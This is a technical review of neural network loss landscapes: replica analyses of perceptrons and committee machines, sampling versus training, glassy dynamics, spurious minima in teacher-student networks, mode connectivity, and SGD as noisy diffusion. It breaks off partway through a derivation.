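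The method is not a proof, because a formula that holds for whole numbers n need not hold near n = 0. The maximisation also requires a guess about the pattern of overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap. This guess is reasonable if the solutions form one region in which almost any two random draws are equally far apart. It fails if the solutions split into clusters, because two draws from the same cluster are more alike than two from different clusters. Physicists call this failure replica symmetry breaking and handle it with more elaborate guesses.

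### A star-shaped set of solutions

If κ is zero or positive, the solutions form a convex region. A negative κ allows small errors, so each example removes only a cap from the sphere, and the remaining region is not convex. This negative-margin perceptron is one of the simplest networks with continuous weights and a non-convex set of solutions.

Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, calculated the training error along direct paths between solutions, which are the shortest arcs on the sphere. Each point on the path from w₁ to w₂ is a weighted average γw₁ + (1 − γ)w₂, scaled back up to the sphere. Between the ends, the average is shorter than w₁ and w₂ by a factor c < 1, so the scaling divides every sum w·ξ by c. If an example's sum is exactly at the limit κ√N at both ends, it becomes (κ/c)√N on the path, which violates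 the constraint because κ is negative. Typical solutions have many sums close to the limit, and the calculated training error is positive everywhere between two of them.

A path from a typical solution to a more robust one can avoid these errors. Suppose all the sums of w₂ are at least k√N, with k greater than κ, and let p be the overlap between w₁ and w₂. Every sum on the path is then at least (γκ + (1 − γ)k)√N/c. If k ≥ κp, this bound never falls below κ√N, because c² exceeds (γ + (1 − γ)p)² by (1 − γ)²(1 − p²). This argument uses only geometry, but the replica calculation is needed to show that such robust solutions exist and to find their overlap with typical ones.

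For κ = −0.5 and α = 1, the condition holds once k is above about −0.171, where p is about 0.34. Any solution at least this robust has a direct path with zero training error to almost every other solution. A set is star-shaped if at least one of its points has such a path to all the others, and the points with this property form its kernel. Typical solutions lie at the tips of the star. The direct path between two of them has errors, but a path that bends once, at a solution in the kernel, has none.

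This picture holds at low constraint densities. Annesi and colleagues used simulated annealing to approximate typical solutions and looked for barriers between them and the most robust solutions they could find. The barriers appeared close to the density at which replica symmetry breaks.

When Annesi and colleagues ran SGD with the cross-entropy loss at low densities and stopped it at the first solution, the direct paths between solutions from independent runs were already error-free. When they started SGD from pairs of typical solutions, the barrier between them disappeared within a few passes through the data. SGD thus ends up in the core of the star, among exponentially rare solutions, whereas a uniform sampler must almost always return solutions from the tips.

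### Sampling the negative-margin perceptron

*Sampling through algorithmic diffusion in non-convex perceptron problems* (Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) analyses whether a uniform sampler for this neuron can work. The method, stochastic localisation, builds up a signal h about a solution it has not yet chosen. At time t, it gives each solution W a probability proportional to exp(h·W − t|W|²/2) and estimates the mean m of this distribution. It then adds mδ plus random noise of variance δ to h, where δ is a short time step, and repeats. The distribution gradually concentrates on a single solution. If the means are exact and the steps are very short, that solution is a uniform draw. The method estimates the means with approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm that refines its estimates for the weights and the examples in turn.

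The replica calculation predicts that the sampler works at every density where replica symmetry holds and fails where it breaks. At κ = −2.5, it fails at 278 examples per weight. So many examples can fit because a random weight setting satisfies 99.4% of them at this κ. In simulations of a neuron with 1,001 weights at κ = −2.1, with 5, 20 and 80 examples per weight, the sums w·ξ of the sampled solutions had the distribution that the theory predicts for uniform draws. A non-convex set of solutions is therefore not enough to make sampling hard when the weights are continuous. With weights of +1 and −1, the calculation predicts failure at every density, in line with the hardness theorem for stable algorithms.

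In part of the region where replica symmetry has broken, an algorithm can find solutions but stochastic localisation cannot sample them. El Alaoui and Sellke studied this algorithm, which is based on message passing, in *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (2020). Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (2024), explain that it provably succeeds at every density where solutions exist, provided that the overlaps between typical solutions fill an interval without a gap. They calculate that this condition holds in that part of the region.

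This is the claimed asymmetry in a network with continuous weights, but the result depends on replica calculations for the geometry and covers only one sampler. Straziota and colleagues note that AMP is conjectured to be the best polynomial-time method for estimating the means, but a sampler does not have to estimate those means.

### A network with a hidden layer

Zambon and colleagues studied a tree committee machine with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU units, each of which receives its own 20 inputs. The network adds the outputs of half the units, subtracts those of the other half, and outputs the sign of the result. Only the 1,000 weights between the inputs and the hidden units are trained. The inputs are random Gaussian numbers, and each label is +1 or −1 at random. Since no two units share inputs, swapping units changes the function, so reordering the hidden layer doesn't create duplicate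 solutions.

Replica calculations for this network take the number of hidden units to infinity, but much more slowly than the number of weights and examples. This is the opposite of the Gaussian process limit, where the width grows and the dataset stays fixed. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi calculated the largest α at which solutions exist. They got 2.93 assuming replica symmetry, 2.66 assuming one level of clusters, and 2.65 assuming the full hierarchy of clusters. The replica-symmetric assumption already becomes unstable at α ≈ 1.72.

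Gradient descent stops finding solutions well before they cease to exist. In Zambon and colleagues' runs it reached zero training error only up to α ≈ 1.8, the interpolation threshold in this setting. With 1,800 examples the network has fewer weights than examples, but it can still fit them all because it only has to get the sign of each output right. Zambon and colleagues call this density under-parametrised, although about 680 weights would in principle be enough for 1,800 examples.

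### Near the threshold, the sampler freezes

At α = 1.8, the network was trained for about ten million steps of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a small penalty on large weights. The training error reached zero. Separately trained solutions had an overlap of about 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53°. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap within a few hundredths of zero, so the solutions are far from independent, but also far from identical.

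HMC chains then started from these solutions. Once such chains equilibrate, two states from the same run are no more alike than two states from different runs. Zambon and colleagues used this as their test and found three temperature regimes:

| Temperature | Training error | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Zero | Close to 1 within a run and about 0.63 between runs, at T = 0.018 |
| 0.18 to 180 | Up to about 0.3 | Nearly the same within and between runs, around 0.6, at T = 18 |
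| Above 180 | Higher still | Very widely spread |

At T = 0.018 the chains stayed close to where they had started, so their samples reflect the starting points rather than the Gibbs distribution. In the middle range the chains moved freely, and the average energy (the loss plus the penalty) rose almost in proportion to the temperature. But the network no longer fitted all the data, and an error of 0.3 is more than halfway to the 0.5 of random guessing. Above T = 180, HMC became inefficient because the random momenta were so large that the simulated motion needed very small time steps to stay accurate.

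The target distribution divides both the loss and the penalty by T, so the penalty acts as a Gaussian prior whose variance shrinks as T falls. The variance is 50 per weight at T = 0.018 and 50,000 at T = 18. Runs at different temperatures therefore have different priors, whereas a Bayesian analysis that varied only the noise in the data would keep the prior fixed.

### Winding paths through a narrow centre

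A frozen chain could mean that high barriers surround each solution on every side. To check, Zambon and colleagues adapted a technique from simulations of protein folding, which they call a double ratchet. Two HMC chains start from two different solutions, and the method keeps track of the smallest distance d_min that they have reached so far. If their present distance d is larger than d_min, the energy gains an extra term

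(k/2)(d − d_min)²,

where k sets the strength of the ratchet. If they come closer than ever before, there is no extra term. The ratchet therefore resists moves apart but never pulls the chains together, and they have to find their own way through the landscape until they meet.

At T = 0.018 the chains met. The training error stayed at zero throughout, and the energy never rose far above its average for that temperature. Straight lines between the two moving points crossed much higher barriers, so the low-loss paths must bend. The trained solutions are therefore connected, and the barrier that stops ordinary HMC seems to be mainly entropic. The ratchet does not solve the sampling problem, because it changes the move probabilities and its states no longer follow the Gibbs distribution.

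The points where the chains met had an average energy of 0.068, compared with 0.085 for the solutions from gradient descent. They were also more similar to one another than the trained solutions were. This suggested that paths between trained solutions have to cross a compact central region.

The researchers explored this region with coupled replicas, which here are actual simulated copies of the network. They started five copies from five trained solutions, tied each to the average of all five, and then strengthened the ties until the copies collapsed onto a single point, the centre. Repeating this from other trained solutions gave a set of centres with a mutual overlap of 0.90 ± 0.03. The energy of the centres was several standard deviations below the average at T = 0.018.

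Even the central region is not flat, since straight lines between two centres cross barriers, although these are lower than the barriers between a centre and a trained solution. With a double ratchet at T = 0.0054, Zambon and colleagues found curved low-energy paths between centres. When they ran the ratchet between a centre and a trained solution, the chain at the centre hardly moved, while the chain at the trained solution slowly fell in energy as it approached. They conclude that the low-loss region is spiky, with the solutions from gradient descent out on the spikes and a narrow, uneven centre where the spikes meet.

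A heated chain does not pass through the centre. At T = 18, the sampled states had an overlap of only 0.58 ± 0.04 with the centres, barely more than the 0.54 ± 0.03 with the trained solutions. The centre has lower energy but takes up too little volume for a warm chain to spend much time there.

### With five weights per example, the freezing disappears

Zambon and colleagues also ran HMC on the same network with 200 examples (α = 0.2) over a wide range of temperatures and found no sign of freezing. Overlaps within runs and between runs had the same distribution, even at T = 0.0006, which is 300 times lower than the temperature at which the chains froze at α = 1.8.

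The shape of the low-loss region also changed with temperature. At most temperatures, the energy along a direct path between two sampled states rose in the middle. At the lowest temperatures this rise vanished, and the energy along the path was lower than at its ends. The researchers describe the region as flat and easy to sample.

Even if the runs agree, the chains could all have missed the same important region. The replica calculation provides a separate check because it gives the energy along such paths for a perfect sampler. At α = 0.2 and T = 0.02, it predicts that the energy falls as the path leaves one state, then rises to a hump in the middle. The simulations gave a curve of the same shape, which came closer to the prediction as the network size increased.

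In this model, the asymmetry between training and sampling is therefore strong near the interpolation threshold and disappears well below it. Gradient descent finds solutions at α = 1.8 that HMC cannot sample in the right proportions, while both tasks are easy at α = 0.2. The spare weights remove the sampler's difficulty here, whereas the original claim attributes the asymmetry to rugged landscapes in over-parametrised networks.

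The ease at α = 0.2 comes partly from the choice of target. In the replica calculation for the cross-entropy loss, the overlap between two samples tends to 1 as T tends to zero, so the Gibbs distribution shrinks towards a single solution instead of spreading over all of them. That solution lies deep inside the region where direct paths are free of errors.

A uniform draw from the solutions would look different. In the calculation, the committee machine's solutions at α = 0.1 form a star-shaped set, like those of the negative-margin perceptron. Direct paths between typical solutions again cross barriers, but direct paths from typical solutions to large-margin ones are free of errors. The HMC runs did not test whether a sampler can cover the tips of this star. Straziota and colleagues' result for the single neuron suggests it may, since α = 0.1 is far below the density of 1.72 where replica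 symmetry becomes unstable, but they did not apply their sampler to a committee machine.

### How far the result reaches

The random-label study compares two densities, so it does not show where between 0.2 and 1.8 the freezing begins, or whether it sets in gradually. Training at α = 1.8 took about ten million steps, which is a lot for 1,000 weights. A fair sample would need more computation, but the study did not measure a mixing time, so we cannot say how much more. A different sampler might do better than HMC at the low temperatures.

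The network is much simpler than those used in practice, with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and no overlap between the inputs of different units. It has no permutation symmetry, which makes the results easier to interpret, because a chain that fails to move between solutions is missing different functions and not just relabelled copies of the same one. The labels are random, so there is no rule to learn, and the study cannot show whether the frozen chains would have predicted new examples well.

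The replica calculations are also limited, because they assume random data and infinitely many weights. Huang and Deng write that early work comparing the loss landscapes of deep networks with disordered magnets similarly relied on assumptions that remain unverified for practical architectures. Most of the studies of continuous weights described here come from one group at Bocconi University in Milan.

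Zambon and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with real images. They trained a similar network, with 1,024 inputs and 32 hidden units that each read one row of the image, to tell cats from dogs in about 820 CIFAR-10 images. Gradient descent reached its limit at a much lower α than with random data, so they chose α = 0.8, just below that limit. The low-loss region was again spiky, with winding paths between solutions. Its centre was larger than with random data, with an average overlap of 0.84 between central points, and the barriers were higher and more irregular. These runs support the description of the landscape near the limit, but they do not test the finding that spare weights make sampling easy, because they did not include networks with many more weights than images.

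## Experiments on what training meets in full networks

Replica calculations do not cover deep networks trained on images, so researchers measure ruggedness in these networks indirectly. They track how the weights move during training, count the runs that get stuck, look for low-loss paths between trained networks, and check where the gradient points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from weights reached during training, or from paths between them.

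### The spin-glass picture

A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms interact through random couplings that no single arrangement can satisfy. In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues proposed that the loss of a deep network resembles the energy of such a system. The usual model for the comparison is the p-spin model. For p = 3, its state is a point σ on a sphere in N dimensions, and its energy is

E = −Σ J_ijk σ_i σ_j σ_k,

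where the sum runs over all triples and each J_ijk is an independent random number. This landscape has many minima at different heights. After a sudden drop from high to low temperature, the system slides down without crossing any barrier and settles among the highest and widest minima. To reach the bottom, it would need a time that grows exponentially with N. On this view, networks train well despite a rugged landscape because the minima that stop them already have a low enough loss.

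In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) tested the analogy by measuring how far the weights move. They trained a network for a waiting time t_w, then recorded the mean squared change in its weights over a further time t. In equilibrium, this change depends only on t. A glass ages, meaning that the longer it has waited, the longer it takes to move a given distance. If the displacement also levels off for a while before growing again, the system is temporarily confined to a local minimum.

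One set of experiments used four networks, from a small fully connected one with about 90,000 weights to an 18-layer ResNet, trained on standard image datasets. Training usually continued long after the networks fitted every image. The loss hardly changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and during this second phase the weights aged. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. After a correction for the changing strength of the gradient noise, the displacement curves for different waiting times coincided, as they would for diffusion along the bottom of the landscape. The ResNet runs were too short to show this last phase clearly. The p-spin model, by contrast, keeps ageing and never reaches its lowest energy.

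Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slow middle phase to flat directions, which become more numerous as the loss falls. The slowdown is not evidence of barriers, because one of the four networks that aged had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, and theory suggests that networks of this type have no barriers when the layer is wide enough.

When they cut that hidden layer to 10 units and trained on CIFAR-10, the loss levelled off above zero. The displacement curves now looked like those of a glass, with signs of confinement followed by ageing that did not stop. This network has about 31,000 weights for 50,000 images. The researchers conjecture that there is a transition between an easy phase, where the network has plenty of weights, and a hard, glassy phase, where it has too few. Testing a single shrunken network is not enough to locate that transition.

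### The interpolation threshold as jamming

Geiger and colleagues compared the interpolation threshold to jamming, a transition in packed particles. At low density, particles that repel each other on contact can all avoid touching, so their energy is zero. Above a critical density some of them must overlap, and the energy becomes positive. Training examples take the place of contacts if the loss for an example with label y = ±1 and network output f is

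½ max(0, 1 − yf)².

An example that the network classifies correctly with enough margin then contributes nothing, like a pair of particles that do not touch.

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) used this loss to train networks with six hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The training set had 60,000 images, each compressed to 10 numbers, and the networks had 4,830 to 34,522 weights. The final loss was about 10⁻² for the smallest networks and fell to around 10⁻¹⁰ for large ones. They place the transition at about 0.18 weights per image, or α ≈ 5.6, whereas the committee machine with random labels reached its limit at α ≈ 1.8. Digit labels follow a rule, which is probably why each weight can fit more of them. Extra weights made zero loss more likely, but some starting points did not lead to it even in networks with far more weights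 than at the transition.

They then ran Langevin dynamics from weights that SGD had found, to see whether the networks relaxed like a glass. In a glass, each particle rattles in a cage of neighbours before it escapes, and the relaxation time grows without limit as the glass cools. On either side of the transition, the networks showed no caging and their relaxation time did not diverge at any positive temperature, though they did age at low temperature. These results partly conflict with the confinement that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw in their 10-unit network, but the two studies used different architectures, losses and kinds of noise. Both found that networks with too few weights end at a positive loss, but whether such networks also behave like a glass seems to depend on the details of the setup.

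These relaxation measurements cover very short distances. In the examples that Kerr Winter and Janssen plot, a weight counts as moved once it changes by 1/400 of the standard deviation of the trained weights. By this measure, a network can relax fully while staying near one solution, so fast relaxation is weak evidence of how long a sampler would need to cover the zero-loss set.

The same study shows that a smooth landscape can be useless. When large weights were penalised by (λ/2)|w|² with λ above about 0.03, the landscape had a single minimum with every weight at zero, where the network outputs zero for every image. Weaker penalties produced many minima with lower loss.

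### Counting the runs that fail

Researchers can rarely count bad minima in experiments on image data, because nobody knows the lowest loss a network could reach. Teacher-student experiments avoid this problem. Researchers train a student network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network of the same kind, so they know a perfect solution exists.

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies student networks trained to match a teacher network. The student has K units and outputs ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_K·x). The teacher has the same form, with M units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over all Gaussian inputs, so there is no finite dataset to memorise. A student with K = M units has just enough to match the teacher exactly, and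 a student with more units is over-parametrised.

They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20 units. To prove that the suspicious endpoints really were next to bad minima, they used exact computer arithmetic to bound three quantities at each one: the length ε of the gradient, the smallest curvature λ, and the size B of the third derivatives nearby. At distance r from the endpoint, the loss must then be higher than at the endpoint by at least

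λr²/2 − εr − Br³/6.

If this is positive for some r, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the sphere encloses a local minimum. All the verified endpoints were within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a local minimum. The method proves that bad minima exist for every size from 6 to 20 when the student and teacher have the same number of units, and for most sizes in that range when the student has one extra unit.

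Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, so they could follow gradient flow with a closed set of equations for these quantities. For a teacher with 20 units, they ran students with 20, 21 and 22 units from 1,000 starts each. Some runs in every group stopped at one of a few discrete loss levels, and more reached the global minimum as the student grew. Larger sets of 10,000 starts per pair of sizes give the shares:

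| Teacher units | Trapped, student of equal size | Trapped, student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 78.0% | 18.1% |
| 17 | 86.8% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 92.5% | 51.5% |
| 20 | 94.8% | – |

One spare unit helps at every size, but less as the networks grow. If the trend continues, a 21-unit student of the 20-unit teacher would still get trapped in more than half of its runs. A second spare unit makes a large difference. For a teacher with 17 units, about 13% of runs succeeded with 17 student units and between 57% and 64% with 18. With 19, 99.6% of runs succeeded in one set and 77.5% in another. The higher figure agrees better with Safran and Shamir, who found no bad minima once the student had two spare units.

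In a trapped student, at least one unit points roughly opposite to the teacher vector v that it should match. The identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) shows why this can be stable. With z = v·x, a unit that points along −v supplies ReLU(−z), so only the linear part v·x is missing. The other M − 1 units can replace most of it if each adds 2v/(M − 1) to its weights. About half are active on a typical input, so together they contribute roughly v·x. For M = 17, this lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.03. It also cancels, to first order, the force that would otherwise turn the reversed unit around. Huang and colleagues call this compensation. In simulations from a master's thesis in the same project, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026), further adjustments reduced the lowest of these loss levels to about 0.0125. The approximation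 improves as M grows, which may help to explain why larger networks get trapped more often.

Adding one unit to the student removes the simplest of these bad minima, in which exactly one unit is reversed. With a 17-unit teacher, 27.5% of runs ended in such a minimum when the student also had 17 units, but none of the 10,000 runs did when it had 18. Many runs with the larger student still ended in minima with two or more reversed units. In this model, over-parametrisation removes some bad minima and makes others harder to reach, but the landscape remains rugged.

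### Paths between trained networks

Two successful training runs from different starting points end at different weights. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found curves of low loss between such endpoints. Garipov and colleagues fixed the two ends of a curve and trained the point that determines its bend, using the loss at random positions along the curve. Draxler and colleagues placed a chain of intermediate networks between the ends and moved each one downhill, with spring forces to keep them apart. Both methods search for a good path, so their success shows that the endpoints are connected. It does not show that a sampler would find the connection, as the committee machine illustrates.

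Straight lines between independent runs usually do meet a barrier. The standard measure is the largest value, over λ between 0 and 1, of

L(λw_a + (1 − λ)w_b) − [λL(w_a) + (1 − λ)L(w_b)],

where w_a and w_b are the weights of the two trained networks.

Part of the barrier comes from the arbitrary order of the hidden units. Suppose the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Network A uses its first unit for x₁ and its second for x₂, while network B does the opposite, and both compute the target exactly. Averaging their weights gives two identical units, each with output ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2). For the input (1, −1), the averaged network outputs 0 instead of 1. Over standard Gaussian inputs, its mean squared error is 0.18, compared with 0.68 for the best constant output. If we swap B's units before averaging, the barrier disappears.

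Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for wide enough networks, a suitable reordering of the hidden units removes most of the barrier between typical SGD solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues then found such reorderings with weight matching, which pairs the hidden units of two networks so that their weights are as close as possible. The method worked only for wide networks. On CIFAR-10, they had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16, another image network, by a factor of four.

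Huang and colleagues also found barriers between reordered copies of the same minimum in the teacher-student model. They calculated paths with the string method, which, like Draxler's method, relaxes a chain of intermediate points. The barriers were clear when student and teacher had equal sizes, but vanished when the student had one extra unit. In the paper, the loss was then constant along the path, while in Huang's thesis it dropped towards zero in the middle. Huang treats the method as exploratory in the thesis because its results were sensitive to numerical details.

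### Very wide networks connect without matching

Researchers had assumed that width helps because it offers more reorderings to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that width is enough without any reordering. They averaged the weights of independently trained networks and measured how far the test accuracy at the midpoint fell below the average of the two originals:

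| Network and data | Widening | Accuracy lost without matching | Accuracy lost with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 16 times | 0.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 16 times | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Matching did worse than plain averaging in three of the four cases, though the results varied considerably between pairs of networks. Randomly shuffling the hidden units before averaging also left the midpoint's accuracy high.

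The explanation is that the two networks hardly interfere with each other. Let h_a and h_b be the activations of the two networks at some layer, and W_a and W_b their next weight matrices. Ito and colleagues found that in wide networks, each matrix sends the other network's activations almost to zero. If the averaged network has activations (h_a + h_b)/2, its next layer therefore computes

½(W_a + W_b) · ½(h_a + h_b) ≈ ¼(W_a h_a + W_b h_b).

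The ReLU function roughly preserves this sum, so each layer adds another factor of ½. After L layers, the averaged network outputs the sum of the two networks' scores, divided by 2^L. It ranks the classes as an ensemble of the two networks would, but with very low confidence.

This low confidence raises the loss even when every predicted class is correct. Ito and colleagues therefore recalibrated the networks by multiplying all their output scores by a single number fitted on 20% of the test images. On the remaining images, the recalibrated networks had a loss barrier below 0.09 at the midpoint in all four cases. Without recalibration, the loss along the line was clearly higher than at its ends.

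A sampler or an optimiser uses the uncorrected loss, so it still faces a barrier along the straight line. However, if the last layer is linear, multiplying its weights and biases by a number multiplies the scores by the same number. Recalibration therefore describes a path that leaves the straight line by enlarging the last layer's weights near the middle. In effect, Ito and colleagues found a very simple curved path that needs one fitted number per point, whereas earlier methods had to search for a whole curve.

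The effect also depends on how the networks were trained. With a weaker penalty on large weights, the weight matrices used more independent directions, the two networks interfered, and the connection failed even in very wide networks. The finding therefore applies to the solutions that SGD reaches under particular settings, not to all solutions of a wide network. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) saw the same effect of width in the mean weights of Bayesian networks, but a large barrier remained when they averaged predictions over sampled weights.

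### Gradients along the path

In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) looked for the detours that a rugged landscape might be expected to cause in training. They ran each training job twice, first to get the final weights w_T and then, in an identical run, to measure the cosine of the angle between each minibatch gradient and w_t − w_T, the vector from the final weights to the current ones. A positive cosine means that a small enough step against the gradient brings the weights closer to w_T.

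The cosine was almost always positive:

| Network and data | Cosine during most of training | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0075 to 0.02 | None |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Above 0.0018 | A few, in the first epoch and near the end |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 (text) | Above 0.05 after the second epoch | None |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) These values are small but well above chance, since two random directions in a space of ten million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. Progress is still slow, even with the best possible step size. Each step then multiplies the distance to w_T by √(1 − γ²), where γ is the cosine. At γ = 0.01, reducing the distance by a factor of e takes about 20,000 steps.

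The endpoint depends on the gradients, since the vector from w_t to w_T is the sum of all the remaining steps, including the next one. Random directions are therefore the wrong comparison. If training were a pure random walk, with n steps of equal length left in unrelated directions, those steps would be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, and the cosine between the next step and the total would be about 1/√n. With 10,000 steps left it would be 0.01, which is within the range measured for CIFAR-10. With 300,000 steps left, or about 60 epochs of ImageNet at 5,000 steps each, it would be 0.0018.

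A positive cosine is therefore weak evidence of a simple landscape, since a random walk with no landscape would also produce one. Guille-Escuret and colleagues advise caution because the endpoint comes from the run itself, and they left out the final epoch, where the effect is strongest. The stability of the cosine is more informative. In a random walk, the cosine would double whenever the number of remaining steps fell to a quarter, but on CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2 it changed little for most of training. On ImageNet it rose throughout training and climbed sharply towards the end, more like a random walk.

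### Failures that the evidence leaves out

Most of these measurements start from successful runs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues first tuned their training settings for good validation accuracy. Mode connectivity experiments compare networks that have already reached low loss. Kerr Winter and Janssen excluded networks whose weights grew without limit during their relaxation runs. These choices make sense for studying successful training, but the resulting measurements cannot show how much of weight space consists of traps.

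Practitioners also select for networks that are easy to train, keeping the architectures, starting distributions and step sizes that work reliably and dropping the rest. Shortcut connections and normalisation layers became standard largely because deep networks were harder to train without them. Since people chose ResNets partly for their smooth training paths, finding such a path in one is limited evidence about other networks. This selection is a more serious problem for claims about sampling, because a sampler must also cover the low-loss regions that training misses. In the binary perceptron, those regions contain almost all the solutions.

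The teacher-student experiments are less exposed to this bias because they count every start. They also show that a small change to the training method can make every run fail. Huang and colleagues fixed the length of each student vector at 1. With 17 units in both networks, about 14% of runs still succeeded, much as before. With 19 student units, no run could reach zero loss, because extra units help only when training can shrink the unneeded ones to zero. A unit of length 1 adds about 0.4 to the output on average, so two surplus units force a loss of at least 0.32, and the best runs reached about 0.355.

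In a stricter version, the student's vectors also had to stay perpendicular to one another. The teacher's vectors meet this constraint, so a perfect solution existed when both networks had 17 units, but none of the 10,000 runs reached it. Most ended at a loss of about 0.2. Training with this constraint did succeed when each network had two units. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger students normally pass through a stage in which several units point in similar directions before each settles on its own teacher vector, and that the constraint prevents this.

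## Whether training itself samples the solutions

Sampling would be much easier if training already did it. The random errors in SGD's gradients resemble the noise in Langevin dynamics, whose long-run distribution is the Gibbs distribution. If SGD were close enough to Langevin dynamics, a network trained for long enough would move through the zero-loss set, spending time in each part in proportion to its Gibbs probability.

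### The diffusion argument

Beren Millidge, who posts on LessWrong as beren, makes this case in the essay *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023). The essay tries to explain why trained networks do well on new data, and its argument starts with volume. Near a minimum with curvatures λ₁, …, λ_d in d directions, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with a volume proportional to

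ε^(d/2)/√(λ₁λ₂⋯λ_d).

In many dimensions, small differences in curvature produce enormous differences in volume. If one minimum has half the curvature of another in each of 1,000 directions, the low-loss ellipsoid around it has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, times the volume. A few very flat regions should therefore hold nearly all of the low-loss volume, and Beren expects a random start to lead to one of them. If it doesn't, the noise in SGD should eventually carry the weights there, because at equilibrium SGD spends time in each region in proportion to its volume.

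Beren also uses this to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. On this account, the weights first reach a small region of poor solutions and then diffuse into a much larger region of good ones. They almost never diffuse back, because the poor region is so much smaller.

Beren calls the essay "pretty uncertain", and its argument assumes that the zero-loss set is connected, that the noise is equally strong in all directions, and that training lasts long enough for the weights to cross the set. The low-loss paths between trained networks support the first assumption, at least for the solutions that training finds. The volume formula also assumes positive curvature in every direction. A reader pointed out on LessWrong that it fails when some curvatures are zero, as most are on the zero-loss set of an over-parametrised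 network. The formula still works for the directions that lead away from the set.

### When SGD noise acts like heat

To find the temperature that corresponds to SGD noise, let C be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. A minibatch of B random examples gives a gradient with covariance C/B around the full gradient, and each step multiplies this noise by the learning rate η. If we measure time as the number of steps times η, one unit of time contains 1/η steps, and the accumulated noise has covariance (1/η) × η²C/B = ηC/B. In the same time, Langevin dynamics adds noise of variance 2T in every direction. If C is a constant c times the identity matrix, the two agree when

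T = ηc/(2B).

Halving the batch size then has the same effect on the temperature as doubling the learning rate. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* states that this equivalence requires the covariance of the gradients to be the same everywhere in weight space and in every direction.

The condition fails near the zero-loss set. With the square loss, the gradient for one example is proportional to the network's error on it, so where every error is zero, every minibatch gradient is zero and SGD stops. Close to the set, the noise is a combination of the gradients of the network's outputs on the training examples, so it pushes the weights across the valley of solutions but not along it. With the cross-entropy loss, the errors never quite reach zero, and a penalty on large weights also preserves some of the noise, but the noise is still far from equal in all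 directions.

Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others changes the long-run distribution of the weights. Under Langevin dynamics at temperature T, the weights have variance T/h in a direction with curvature h, so they vary less in directions with higher curvature. For the cross-entropy loss of a well-calibrated network, the covariance of the gradients near a minimum is approximately proportional to the Hessian. The noise is then stronger in directions with higher curvature, and the weights have about the same variance in every direction with positive curvature.

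SGD can still be a useful sampler around a single solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which approaches an optimum and then keeps moving around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the points it visits around the optimum approximates the posterior. But this distribution is centred on one optimum, so the result does not show that SGD travels between distant solutions.

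### Curvature rises along low-loss paths

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied whether noisy training can move along the low-loss paths between solutions. They trained Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They found paths between pairs of trained networks with the chain-of-networks method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss fell slightly just inside the ends of each path and stayed nearly constant in between, so there was no energy barrier.

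The curvature, however, rose steeply towards the middle. Di Carlo and colleagues found this rise in both the measured largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the estimated sum of all its eigenvalues. The leading curvatures, which they estimated from 1,024 training images, also all increased together. The drop in loss near the ends cannot explain this, because the curvature kept rising where the loss was constant.

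### Why steeper walls act as a barrier

A valley with a level floor can still be hard to cross if its walls become steeper. The simplest example has one coordinate y along the valley and one coordinate x across it, with loss

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x².

The floor at x = 0 has zero loss for every y, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. At temperature T, x has a Gaussian distribution with variance T/g(y). The force along the valley is −½g′(y)x². If x fluctuates much faster than y moves, we can replace x² by its average, which gives a force of

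−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −(T/2) · d ln g(y)/dy.

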